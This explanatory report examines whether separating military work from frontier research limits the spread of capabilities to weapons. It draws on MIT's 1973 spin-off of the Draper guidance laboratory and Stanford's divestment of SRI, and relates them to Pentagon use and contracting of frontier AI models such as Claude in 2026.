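# Does separating military AI work from frontier research limit the spread of AI capabilities to weapons?

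## What would separating military AI work from frontier research mean, and how could one tell whether it worked?

Organizational separation means giving military work a different owner, management, staff or site from the research it draws on. American universities adopted it around 1970, when students and faculty objected to weapons research, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use versions of it today. It can settle an argument inside an institution, but it is harder to establish whether it also keeps a technology out of weapons.

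The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up its missile guidance laboratory in 1973, but the laboratory's missile work continued. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the Instrumentation Laboratory worked on guidance for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles and received about $27 million, half its yearly budget, from the Pentagon. After protests, MIT gave the laboratory up, and it became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 1973, according to its own history (Draper Laboratory, 2019). In a later annual report quoted by The Harvard Crimson, Draper still called guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems its "principal endeavor". Some of the protest also moved to Draper, where a group of local residents gathered every Monday.

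The same doubt applies to AI. If a company hands its military work to another organization, its best models might stay out of weapons, reach them later, or reach them just as soon through somebody else.

### Frontier AI, diffusion and weapons use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, but it includes specialized models and excludes military settings from its scope. Under such a definition the frontier moves, so a model kept separate from military work today will fall behind the frontier as other developers' models improve.

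Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the organization that first has it to other users and uses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model one way this happens. They treat an AI model's performance as depending on how much a developer spends on computing for training and how efficiently that spending produces performance. Efficiency rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same budget buys a better model and a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In this account, the biggest spenders reach a new ability first, and smaller spenders reach it later as its cost falls.

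A developer that shared nothing with any military could keep a capability from militaries only until another developer, willing to sell, reached the same level. A user can also get a capability without training a model, by paying for online access, downloading a model its developer has released, or stealing one.

Weapons use means using an AI system to find, select or attack targets, or to design weapons. It excludes office work, logistics and maintenance, even when soldiers do them. One clear example of weapons use is the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. It helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran in February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven contained Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans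 Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes military planners using Claude to sort information and decide on targets and priorities. The article calls Claude a decision support system, "not a weapon". That description is fair, but using Claude to choose targets is still a weapons use because the definition depends on how a system is used.

A Pentagon pilot program from October 2026 that applies AI to the department's procedures for classifying and declassifying information does not count. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes it as a way to fix outdated paperwork.

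Whether translation counts as a weapons use of AI is disputed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes Israeli forces using foundation models, general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks, to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, which helped identify targets. Using the same software to translate a foreign newspaper would be office work. Translation should sensibly count as a weapons use when it informs a decision about whom or what to strike. Outsiders can seldom apply that test, because the same model on the same network may do both jobs.

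*The LLM Mirage* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, listing mass-produced propaganda and deepfakes alongside automatic target recognition as military capabilities to control. Much of the public argument is about a narrower category, autonomous weapons, which a Pentagon directive defines as systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the US definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. It can still be unclear whether a particular weapon qualifies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Some analysts called it fully autonomous after reports that it had attacked retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator,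 but its maker insists that a human operator conducts its strikes.

A company that bars its AI from fully autonomous weapons may still allow other weapons uses. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms against fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of US citizens, and that the Pentagon rejected them. Neither term would have kept Claude out of Maven, where people approve the targets.

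### Forms of separation, from a separate team to a ban

In the mildest form of separation, an institution assigns its military projects to a separate team, sometimes at its own site. MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a report on access to scientific information, examined classified research on campus and also held that the university could help its faculty serve national security needs. Under such an arrangement, the same people may work on both military projects and frontier research.

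A subsidiary adds a legal boundary. In June 2022 Google created Google Public Sector, a subsidiary with its own board of directors, to sell the parent's cloud and AI products to US public bodies (Kurian, *Introducing Google Public Sector*, 2022). Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told Defense One that one purpose was to help add the security-cleared staff and buildings required to bid on Pentagon work (*New Google Division Will Take Aim at Pentagon Battle-Network Contracts*, 2022). This kind of separation makes military contracts easier to win.

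A company can also make a separate model for a classified network, a government computer network that is cut off from the public internet and cleared for secret information. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes custom models that only people in classified environments can use. How far such a model separates military work from frontier research depends on the task. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), military drones run on different models from the ones frontier companies develop, but in scientific, engineering and military research the civilian and military models are likely to be similar. A drone's vision system can therefore be developed separately, while a model that helps engineers with difficult calculations is much the same whether they design turbines or warheads.

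A developer can sell its model to an integrator, an outside contractor that builds the model into a military system, so that another company stands between the developer and the soldier. Palantir did this when it put Claude into what Anthropic calls "mission workflows on classified networks". Divestment goes further because the parent gives up ownership of a laboratory, which then continues under another owner or on its own, as Draper did.

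The most extreme form of separation is a ban without a successor, where the institution stops the work and nobody inherits the staff or the contracts. MIT tried something close to this before it divested. It declared it would take no new contracts for weapons, and its president, Howard Johnson, told the faculty in October 1969 that the Polaris and Poseidon guidance contract would lapse. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that he also said MIT might have to sever its ties with the laboratories if it could not find other money for them.

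Two types of American institution do not fit neatly on this scale. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research center that a university, nonprofit or company runs under long-term contract to a US agency, with limits on its other business. A university affiliated research center (UARC) is a university laboratory with a long-term Defense Department contract to maintain particular skills. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists ten FFRDCs that the department sponsors, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and fifteen UARCs.

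This ordering is based on how much ownership and control the parent gives up, which is a poor guide to how well each arrangement limits the spread of capabilities. An integrator may receive a complete frontier model from a company with which it shares no owner, director or employee, while a military team in the same building as the researchers may get only advice.

### What can cross the boundary

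People move between civilian and military work, and they bring tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice and contact with practitioners and never fully written down. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military programs recruit civilian AI researchers, often without clear disclosure. Military programs can also use published knowledge without recruiting anyone. The same paper finds that many AI weapons already in service rely on models and tools from civilian research.

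Equipment crosses from commercial to military use when a supplier installs its machines in military facilities. Google Cloud, for example, sells an "air-gapped" computing appliance, one with no connection to outside networks, that the Pentagon has authorized for secret data. Model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up an AI model, cross as a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, whereas a missile guidance customer who wanted the next design still needed the engineers. Releasing weights to the public is irreversible, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and the developer gives up any control over later use.

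Money and requirements also pass from the military to the research laboratories. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (the maker of Grok). Biddle obtained the contract documents through a lawsuit, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that they cover prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the requirements for OpenAI included "minimal refusal rates". Anthropic built its Claude Gov models using feedback from government customers, and they refuse less often when they handle classified material. Even if a boundary kept every engineer and file inside the laboratory, the customer could still shape what the laboratory builds.

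Others want separation for security reasons. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, because these models open military systems to new kinds of attack, and because adversaries can draw surveillance and targeting abilities from the same products and the personal data inside them. An army that built all its own models separately would meet much of this concern but might have as many AI weapons as before, so success by this standard wouldn't show that frontier capabilities had stayed out of weapons.

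### Relocated share and delay

Two measures make the cases comparable. The first asks how much of the work moved:

Relocated share = displaced work that continues elsewhere / all displaced work

One can count the work by contract value or by staff. A share of 0 means that the work stopped, and a share of 1 means that all of it went on under someone else. The second measure asks how much time the separation cost the military user:

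Delay = date of military availability with separation − date without it

A hypothetical university laboratory has contracts worth $100 million a year for software that identifies vehicles in drone video, and 60 specialists do the work. When the university divests, contracts worth $90 million and 45 of the specialists move to a new nonprofit. The other 15 specialists stay on campus, and the remaining $10 million of work stops. The relocated share is 0.9 by contract value (90/100) and 0.75 by staff (45/60).

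If the work had stayed at the university, the software would have reached troops in January 2030. The nonprofit first has to find a building it can get cleared, buy computers, and teach its new hires what the missing 15 knew, so it delivers the software 18 months later, in July 2031. An auditor who read only the contracts would miss this delay and conclude that almost nothing had changed.

The relocated share can also be low when separation causes no delay. Suppose a firm cancels a $100 million project, and a rival does $10 million of work to adapt a finished product and delivers it on the original date. The relocated share is 0.1 and the delay is zero. Delay can also be negative. If a subsidiary with security-cleared staff and buildings wins and completes work that its parent could not have bid for, the separation has brought the delivery date forward.

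A model can be on a government network long before military users can do what civilians do with it, so availability should be dated from when those users can perform the task in question. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offered frontier models but no way to build agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for the user.

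### The date nobody observes

The delay caused by separation can't be measured directly, because one of the two dates being compared never occurs. Once MIT had divested the laboratory, no one could observe when the next guidance system would have been ready had MIT kept the laboratory. That date has to be estimated from other evidence, and there are three possible sources.

One way to tell whether separation worked is to compare an organization that separated with a similar one that did not. *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (The Tech, 2024) records that MIT spun off Draper but kept its other defense laboratory, Lincoln. The two laboratories shared a university, a period and a main customer, but they did different work. MIT also did not choose at random which one to release, since critics had singled out Draper's missile work. The separation was incomplete too, because MIT still has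 a strong academic relationship with Draper. If the two laboratories served the military equally well, that might mean that ownership matters little, or only that this separation was weak.

A before-and-after comparison measures an organization against its own past. In 1969, half the Instrumentation Laboratory's budget came from the Pentagon. *18 arrested in Draper Lab protest* reports that in the early 1980s a student arrested for trespassing at Draper put the defense share of its income at three quarters. These figures suggest that the laboratory relied more on military work after the split, but the later one comes from an opponent of the laboratory, and both are shares of a changing total. The laboratory had also built guidance for the Apollo moon program, as the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* notes, and Apollo flew its last mission in 1972. Losing that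 income would raise the defense share even if Pentagon funding stayed the same.

For AI, the most useful proxy for the effect of separation is the time a customer needs to replace a supplier. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026. Vincent reports that on September 10 Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the Maven targeting work had moved "months ago". On those figures, replacing Anthropic took less than half a year for targeting and a little more than that for most of the other classified work.

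Replacement time is still only a proxy for delay. If the old model keeps running until the new one is ready, the user never loses the capability, so replacement time overstates the delay. It also understates the delay an early refusal would have caused, because the replacements went into systems that engineers had already built around Claude. Michael also had reason to describe the change as quick and easy while his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

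The length of the delay also depends on who else is willing to sell. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. In March 2026 the department struck deals to use models from OpenAI and xAI on classified networks, and it later added Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, the next company to withdraw would probably cause a shorter delay than Anthropic did.

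## What happened to missile guidance research after MIT spun off its laboratory?

MIT had two defense laboratories. It spun off the Instrumentation Laboratory (later Draper), which was in Cambridge beside the campus, and kept Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar, communications and missile defense at a suburban site near an Air Force base. If university ownership affects how much weapons research a laboratory does, the amount of weapons research at the two should have diverged after the split.

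In *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger (2011) reconstructs the dispute from the records of the panel MIT set up to investigate both laboratories. Draper's own histories are good for dates and technical detail, but Draper is an interested party. Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag wrote *Draper at 25* partly as participants. Hoag represented the Instrumentation Laboratory on the MIT panel, and O'Connor served on the task force that arranged the split.

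### Two laboratories in 1969

According to Bridger, the Instrumentation Laboratory spent about $53 million in 1967, almost a quarter of it on subcontractors. In 1968 it employed about 1,900 people, a third of them engineers and scientists. All employees, including students, needed a security clearance. At the height of the Apollo program, half the staff worked on NASA contracts, according to Morgan and colleagues.

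Lincoln got 98 percent of its funding from the Pentagon. Its scientists studied the traces that warheads and decoys leave as they fall through the atmosphere, so that a missile defense could tell them apart. They also did radio astronomy and analyzed seismic data. Some of Lincoln's work went to Vietnam, including a mobile radar to guard an American camp by detecting people on the move. According to an MIT fact sheet, 40 percent of Lincoln's research was classified, although staff told the panel that most of the classified material was background documents from the government. MIT had already moved the systems engineering of an air defense network out of Lincoln in the 1950s, when it created the MITRE Corporation to take over that work.

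### What the guidance work consisted of

A ballistic missile can steer only while its rocket engines burn. After that the warhead coasts, so its landing point depends on its position and velocity at the moment of release. An inertial guidance system calculates these without radio signals or a view of the ground. Gyroscopes measure how the missile turns, and accelerometers measure how its velocity changes. Starting from a known position, a computer adds up the changes, steers the missile, and shuts off the engines at the right speed. Roger Woodbury, the laboratory's deputy director, compared the system to being carried around in a closed closet with instruments that show where you are and how fast you are going.

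An enemy cannot jam such a system, but small errors in it grow. If the velocity is wrong by one meter per second at release, 20 minutes of coasting will put the warhead more than a kilometer off. Launching from a submarine is harder because the starting point moves, and the submarine's own navigation system has to supply it. Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023) gives the accuracy of the first two versions of Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, as about two nautical miles, meaning that half the warheads would be expected to land within that distance of the target. The third version cut the distance to half a mile.

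Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, could carry up to 14 small warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), and send each to a different target. Its guidance system had to keep working after the main engines stopped, setting a slightly different course before releasing each warhead. The laboratory designed better gyroscopes and accelerometers for Poseidon, and a more powerful computer based on the one it had built for Apollo. Opponents feared that MIRVs would speed up the arms race. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which MIT faculty had just founded, warned that successful flight tests would be "irreversible".

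The laboratory left mass production to industry. As the Navy's "design agent", it designed the system, built prototypes, supported the flight tests and then gave companies such as General Electric and Raytheon the drawings they needed to produce it. Engineers from Raytheon, Honeywell and other contractors worked at the laboratory as residents, and its founder, Charles Stark Draper, said he kept salaries low to encourage his own staff to move to industry. By 1969, other organizations therefore already had much of MIT's knowledge of missile guidance.

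### The Pounds Panel

MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed the Review Panel on Special Laboratories in April 1969, after a one-day research stoppage on March 4 and further protests. William Pounds, dean of the business school, chaired it. The members included engineering professors, staff from both laboratories, several students, the physicist Victor Weisskopf and the former MIT president Julius Stratton. The linguist Noam Chomsky joined a few weeks later.

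Experts told the panel that if MIT stopped its missile work, the MIRV research would continue at Raytheon and General Electric, at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had advised presidents on science and had quit his Pentagon posts over Vietnam, expected only somewhat "inferior guidance for Poseidon". Woodbury estimated that without the laboratory, industry might have needed another two decades to make the same advances in inertial guidance. These views are compatible, since Woodbury was talking about inventing the technology and the others about continuing the work once industry had the designs. All of them came from people with long careers in defense research.

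The panel reported in May and again in October 1969. The majority wanted MIT to keep both laboratories, move them toward civilian research, involve more students and reduce the barriers that security clearances created. A standing committee would advise MIT's president on new contracts. The majority also wanted the Poseidon work to end at once, arguing that MIT should not build prototypes or weapons ready for deployment.

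Time's *Universities* describes the panel as unanimous about Poseidon but sharply split over the Instrumentation Laboratory's work on aircraft that take off and land vertically. Most members defended that project because such aircraft might carry passengers between cities, but Chomsky argued that their main use would be to put down insurgencies. The panel also criticized Lincoln's people-detecting radar, but suggested that Lincoln should have transferred it to the military when it was ready for testing. Such a rule would let MIT do the early research on a weapon as long as someone else finished it.

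In his dissent, which the panel printed with its report, Chomsky proposed stricter limits on the work than the majority did, but he still opposed giving up the laboratories. He wanted MIT to ban work on MIRVs, chemical and biological weapons, counterinsurgency and the deployment of missile defenses, while allowing research that was strictly defensive or deterrent. A committee of students, faculty and staff could review every contract above $50,000. The majority had declined to judge national military policy. Chomsky replied that such judgments were "inescapable" at an institution devoted to science and technology, since accepting a defense contract was already a political decision. He conceded in a memo to Pounds that if the restrictions on Lincoln were too strict, the Defense Department might take over that laboratory, so his plan could also have ended in separation.

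Other members did not share the majority's hopes. Jonathan Kabat, a graduate student in biology, wondered whether any technical research on weapons could avoid feeding the arms race. Peter Gray, from the alumni council, thought weapons work was immoral but doubted that the laboratories could convert to anything else. Outside MIT, a New York Times editorial praised the plan to keep the laboratories. It warned that a spin-off would lead the armed services to build more laboratories of their own or give huge contracts to aerospace companies, and that university scientists would lose influence over military policy.

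### Why conversion failed

The advocates of conversion had a working example on campus. In 1966 MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory held $300,000 in defense contracts, all relevant to missile reentry and space exploration. Its faculty decided this was unbalanced and looked for civilian problems that used the same science, such as smoke from power plants, desalination and bladder infections. By 1969 the laboratory's outside contracts had doubled in value, and only 35 percent of the money came from defense. On those figures, its defense funding fell from $300,000 to about $210,000, so most of the change came from new civilian money.

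The Instrumentation Laboratory would have had to do the same with a budget nearly 90 times as large. It had a few civilian products, including an instrument for measuring the viscosity of blood, but NASA was the only civilian agency offering it tens of millions of dollars. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* reports that Draper did not object to a new laboratory for urban problems but thought the shortage of civilian funding would drive some investigators away from MIT. A union representing 860 laboratory employees threatened to seek an injunction if MIT curtailed its research support.

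MIT tried the panel's approach anyway. In September 1969, its governing board announced a ban on new contracts to design and develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". The existing Poseidon contract was exempt. Johnson replaced Draper with a civil engineer and declared the academic year a trial period. The chemist John Sheehan led the new standing committee, which laboratory staff called the "morals committee". It reviewed proposals from both laboratories against nine criteria, including intellectual challenge, national importance, civilian uses and distance from a specific weapons system.

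Protests continued, the committee deadlocked, and faculty opinion moved toward giving up the laboratory. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, from the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory that had been the model for conversion, told colleagues that he now favored divestment. He argued that the federal budget was the cause of military research on campus, and that converting MIT's laboratories would only increase competition for scarce civilian funds. Johnson announced the divestment in May, saying that MIT had no right to go on imposing "a restriction that neither the laboratory nor its contractors are willing to accept".

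Johnson's explanation shows that by then MIT could either enforce its rule and watch the laboratory shrink, or release the laboratory from the rule. It chose to preserve the laboratory's capability, the opposite of what most protesters had wanted. Morgan and colleagues note that many student activists had never asked for a separation. They wanted the weapons work to stop or give way to peaceful research.

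### From MIT division to independent company

The laboratory spent the next three years as a separate division of MIT with its own board. A task force considered selling it to its employees or to a large defense contractor, but decided to make it an independent nonprofit corporation, which it became in 1973. The government had to approve the transfer of each contract from MIT to the new company. Morgan and colleagues report that all of them were transferred, with help from John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, who later joined Draper's board. The new company's first president, Robert Duffy, had run missile guidance programs as an Air Force general.

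Counted by the contracts in force on the day of independence, the relocated share was therefore 1. The staff mostly stayed together too, although Bridger mentions some early turbulence and staff reductions. The available counts come from different sources and may not define staff in the same way:

| Year | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | About 1,900 | Bridger |
| 1969 | 2,248 | Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist, cited by Bridger |
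| 1988 | Slightly over 2,000 | Morgan and colleagues |
| 1995 | 1,104 | Morgan and colleagues |
| Undated, later | About 1,400 | Center for Land Use Interpretation |

The large fall came 15 years or more after the split. Morgan and colleagues attribute it to the end of Trident II missile development, lower defense spending as the Cold War ended, and a law that made it harder for agencies to give Draper contracts without competition. They also say that revenue grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s, but give no dollar figures. The evidence on the Pentagon's share of Draper's income is even weaker because the apparent rise after 1969 rests on a protester's estimate. Nothing in these figures suggests that independence reduced Draper's military work.

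### Did any missile arrive late?

The only hint of a delay concerns the guidance system for Trident I, the missile that followed Poseidon. The laboratory was preparing a proposal to design the system during the trial year. According to Morgan and colleagues, doubts about whether the work met MIT's new standard delayed the decision to release the proposal. They do not say for how long, but the trial ended in May 1970, so the delay probably lasted months rather than years. In 1971, while the laboratory was still legally a division of MIT, the Navy gave it overall responsibility for the guidance system. Trident I first flew in January 1977 and entered service in October 1979.

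MIT's rule caused the hold-up, and the decision to divest ended it. Separation may have brought Trident's guidance system forward, compared with a future in which MIT kept the laboratory and enforced its policy. Neither Bridger nor the company's accounts show any sign that separation delayed a missile program, compared with MIT carrying on as it had before 1969. Draper dates the start of Trident I's development to 1971, so even the months lost on the proposal may not have delayed the Navy.

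The later record looks much the same. In the 1970s Draper developed the measurement unit that the Air Force chose for its MX missile, later called Peacekeeper, and helped the contractor Northrop take it into production. The missile first flew in 1983 and became operational in 1986. Morgan and colleagues claim that the guidance system for Trident II, which entered service in 1990, had its first flight test on the day the laboratory had promised six years earlier. Their account is a company's souvenir history, which is more likely to mention punctual projects than late ones, but a serious gap in the Navy's main nuclear program would have been hard to leave out of every account.

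The change of owner did so little harm to the schedule because Draper kept its engineers, its contracts and its customer. The Navy's policy was to keep a guidance team together from the first design through years of service at sea, so the engineers' tacit knowledge moved with them. Independence also allowed the company to charge a fee on its contracts, spend part of the proceeds on research of its own choosing, and make decisions without the university's approval. Under MIT, it designed guidance systems while the Navy acted as prime contractor, but since 2001 Draper has been the prime contractor for the Trident II system, responsible for repair and fleet support as well as design.

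A more accurate guidance system for Poseidon never reached the fleet, but for reasons unrelated to who owned the laboratory. The laboratory had added a sensor that sighted a star after the engines stopped and used it to correct errors in the launch position. This would have made the missile more effective against protected targets such as silos. Draper says the system never entered production because of political concerns that it might let the United States destroy Soviet missiles before they could be launched, known as a first-strike capability. Trident I later used the star sensor, which helped it match Poseidon's accuracy at twice the distance. Of the three missiles, only Trident II, deployed in 1990, had a guidance system designed around protected targets. The decision not to buy the more accurate Poseidon system appears to have delayed this capability for years.

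### What still passed between MIT and Draper

When they split, MIT and Draper agreed that MIT graduate students could continue doing thesis research at Draper. According to the company's 1979 annual report, cited in Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, a third of its directors had MIT affiliations. More than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. The MIT catalog described the work students would do as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the annual report listed the same work as the Trident I and cruise missiles.

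Over its first 25 years, Draper supported 725 MIT graduate students through to their degrees, an average of 29 a year. It also paid for more than $2 million of research on university campuses in fiscal year 1997. *Draper*, a page in MIT's catalog, describes similar arrangements today. A Draper staff member and an MIT professor jointly supervise each Draper Scholar's thesis, and Draper pays the student's tuition and stipend. Draper also hires undergraduates, and MIT faculty work with its staff on research "with a national security focus". That description is franker than the one in 1979, though the page still doesn't name any weapons. The page doesn't give student numbers or board affiliations either, so readers can't tell from it whether the connection between Draper and MIT has weakened.

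The split changed what happens on campus. Johnson remembered being surprised, when he was new to MIT, that some student theses were classified. In 2002 an MIT committee under the aeronautics professor Sheila Widnall recommended that no classified research be done on campus and that no thesis require a security clearance. The historian Stuart Leslie, whom Bridger quotes, concluded that in every way that mattered, "nothing had changed except on paper." That seems right for the missiles, and students who wanted to work on them could still do so a short walk away. But a student at MIT could now get an engineering degree without working with classified documents.

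### Lincoln under MIT

MIT kept Lincoln because it judged that Lincoln's programs, unlike the Instrumentation Laboratory's, complied with the policy against developing operational weapons. Bridger suggests two further reasons. Lincoln's analysts had found serious weaknesses in a proposed American missile defense system, which gave the laboratory some credit with critics of the arms race, and its suburban site gave MIT a place to put classified research away from the protests.

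For a few years Lincoln branched out into health and energy. But by the early 1980s, about a quarter of its budget came from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles. An MIT committee that began work in 1986 found that the program sponsored "a major fraction" of Lincoln's work but only a minor fraction of research on campus, according to MIT News. A 1986 review also concluded that Lincoln had not followed the Pounds Panel's advice to take on more civilian research. John Deutch, then MIT's provost, said the 1969 strategy "has just not worked out" and blamed priorities in Washington, but MIT kept the laboratory. Lincoln still does some civilian work. MIT's report for 2020–21 describes a small satellite for observing storms alongside work on chemical and biological defense.

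Both the laboratory that MIT kept and the one it spun off continued military work, and the latter still made weapons. Both broadened their work a little in the early 1970s and took part in the military buildup of the 1980s. The simplest explanation is that each did the work that the federal government funded, as Shapiro had predicted in 1970, and that ownership made little difference.

Comparing Lincoln Laboratory with the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became Draper, can't settle how much the spin-off mattered, because the two differed in ways that would have affected their paths under any owner. Lincoln mostly did research and testing, which MIT's rule allowed, while the Instrumentation Laboratory completed designs for missiles that the Navy was about to buy. Lincoln started with 98 percent of its funding from the Pentagon, so its defense share could hardly rise, while Draper's could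 rise much further. The Navy had also relied on the Instrumentation Laboratory for missile guidance since the 1950s, so it had a strong reason to protect the laboratory through the change of owner.

A better comparison would be with a laboratory like Draper that stayed at MIT under an enforced ban on weapons development. MIT came close to this arrangement in 1969–70 but abandoned it after one academic year. Had it continued, the Trident contract would probably have gone to another organization, and the delay would have been the months or years its engineers needed to catch up. The witnesses who expected General Electric and Raytheon to take over Poseidon thought the main penalty would be a higher price. But Trident's guidance system was a new design, so finding a replacement team might have taken longer.

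## Where did classified work go when Stanford and other universities gave it up?

Stanford University made two decisions about military research in the spring of 1969, while MIT was still debating its own. On April 24 the academic senate passed rules that in effect ended classified research on campus. On May 13 the trustees voted to divest the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that did contract research in nearby Menlo Park. Leslie (1993) follows both decisions in *The Cold War and American Science*. The campus rules left researchers looking for somewhere else to take their contracts, while the trustees' vote only changed the ownership of SRI, which already had its own staff and contracts.

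### SRI and the campus laboratories

Stanford set up SRI in 1946 to do research for industry in the western United States. Commercial clients did not bring in enough money, and SRI survived its early years on about $600,000 in advances from the university. A new director then pursued military contracts, and revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million in a few years. By 1965 the government supplied 82 percent of SRI's revenue. The military accounted for 78 percent of that government money, or about 64 percent of all revenue.

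In 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff and $64 million in contract revenue, while Stanford had 1,000 faculty members and $76 million. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, and Stanford held $16.4 million. SRI's military contracts equaled about half of its $58 million revenue that year. That is a lower share than in 1965, but the value of the contracts SRI held may not match what it earned from them in 1969.

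SRI's projects included land reform in Vietnam, counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand and chemical weapons. Bauer and Cleaver, two students who wrote a dissenting report on SRI in 1969, also listed studies of missile defense and nuclear fallout. They argued that SRI "helped produce the demand" for military research, for example by studying in 1948 how fast the country could build an air fleet for war. If they were right, closing SRI might have ended some work permanently, because no other contractor would have proposed it. But by their own account, SRI's big shift to government work came after the Korean War broke out, with the government share of its research rising from 23 to 45 percent during 1950.

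Stanford's on-campus classified work was done in the Stanford Electronics Laboratories. In 1966 the university admitted that they had been studying electronic communications and surveillance for the CIA for eight years. William Rambo, who ran the laboratories, played down the secrecy, saying that virtually all the faculty and a third of the students held security clearances. A faculty committee studied the question for a year and largely endorsed the existing policy. In April 1969, protesters occupied one of the laboratory buildings for nine days. The dean of engineering promised to accept no more classified contracts and to end the current ones as fast as possible, and the senate passed its rules within days.

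### Three plans for SRI

Stanford's acting president had appointed a committee on SRI in October 1968. Its members were five faculty, five students and two presidential appointees (Hartwig, 2010, *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records*). Seven of the twelve signed the majority statement, according to the contents list published by A3M Reunion, an archive of the protest movement. They wanted Stanford to sell SRI to itself under restrictive covenants, which were binding promises not to work on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" subjects. Some members thought such promises were too vague to enforce and preferred to sell SRI for the best price and spend the money on something worthwhile.

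Committee members Bauer and Cleaver were in a minority that wanted Stanford to keep SRI and convert it to peaceful research under university control. They feared that selling it, with or without covenants, would let the military work continue. They also objected to the committee's comparison of the costs and benefits of different legal arrangements, which they said ignored the conflict of interest between the students and faculty and the businessmen who served as trustees. Many protesters agreed about conversion. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* reproduces research guidelines that protesters printed in the occupied laboratory, which called for an end to war research and for new centers of peaceful research. A milder petition in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* asked for closer university control and no new contracts for counterinsurgency or for chemical and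 biological warfare.

SRI's staff disliked both plans. They thought they could never afford to buy SRI, and they found the idea of an oversight committee insulting. In a poll, they showed little sympathy for any restrictions on contracts.

The trustees voted to divest SRI without restrictions and said they hoped it would do more socially useful work. They argued that imposing covenants or ordering reforms would cripple a first-rate research organization. They also argued that merging SRI with the university would go against its staff's wishes and commit Stanford to contract research on a scale "completely foreign" to its idea of a university. Stanford gave up SRI to avoid damaging it, as MIT did with a laboratory of its own a year later. The trustees seem to have assumed that SRI's military work would continue.

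Covenants would have bound only SRI. Among nonprofit research corporations, SRI ranked third in military contracts, just behind MITRE and just ahead of RAND, so the Pentagon could have asked either of them, or a private company, for another counterinsurgency study. SRI's field staff in Thailand would have been harder to replace, and they would have had to leave SRI or work on something else. Covenants might therefore have caused some delay, most likely in projects that depended on local experience.

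### What Stanford received

The trustees presented the terms in January 1970. SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At the 1969 revenue of $58 million, the payment would be $580,000 a year:

$25 million / $580,000 per year ≈ 43 years

With revenue growing by 5 percent a year, SRI would have finished paying in about 24 years. SRI could afford the purchase on these terms because it needed no large sum at the start. The terms also gave Stanford a continuing share of SRI's revenue, including $10,000 of every $1 million from military work.

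Bridger reports that Stanford had considered mortgage documents making research restrictions a condition of a loan to SRI. The restrictions would presumably have ended when SRI repaid the loan. With a repayment period like the one the trustees chose, they might have lasted decades, well beyond the war that prompted them.

### The contracts that left campus

The Stanford Electronics Laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that no longer qualified under the senate's rules. Many researchers talked of leaving with their contracts. By the fall, one of the laboratories, the Systems Techniques Laboratory, had closed. Twenty-five of its staff went to SRI with $800,000 in contracts and $300,000 to cover overhead. Six others started businesses.

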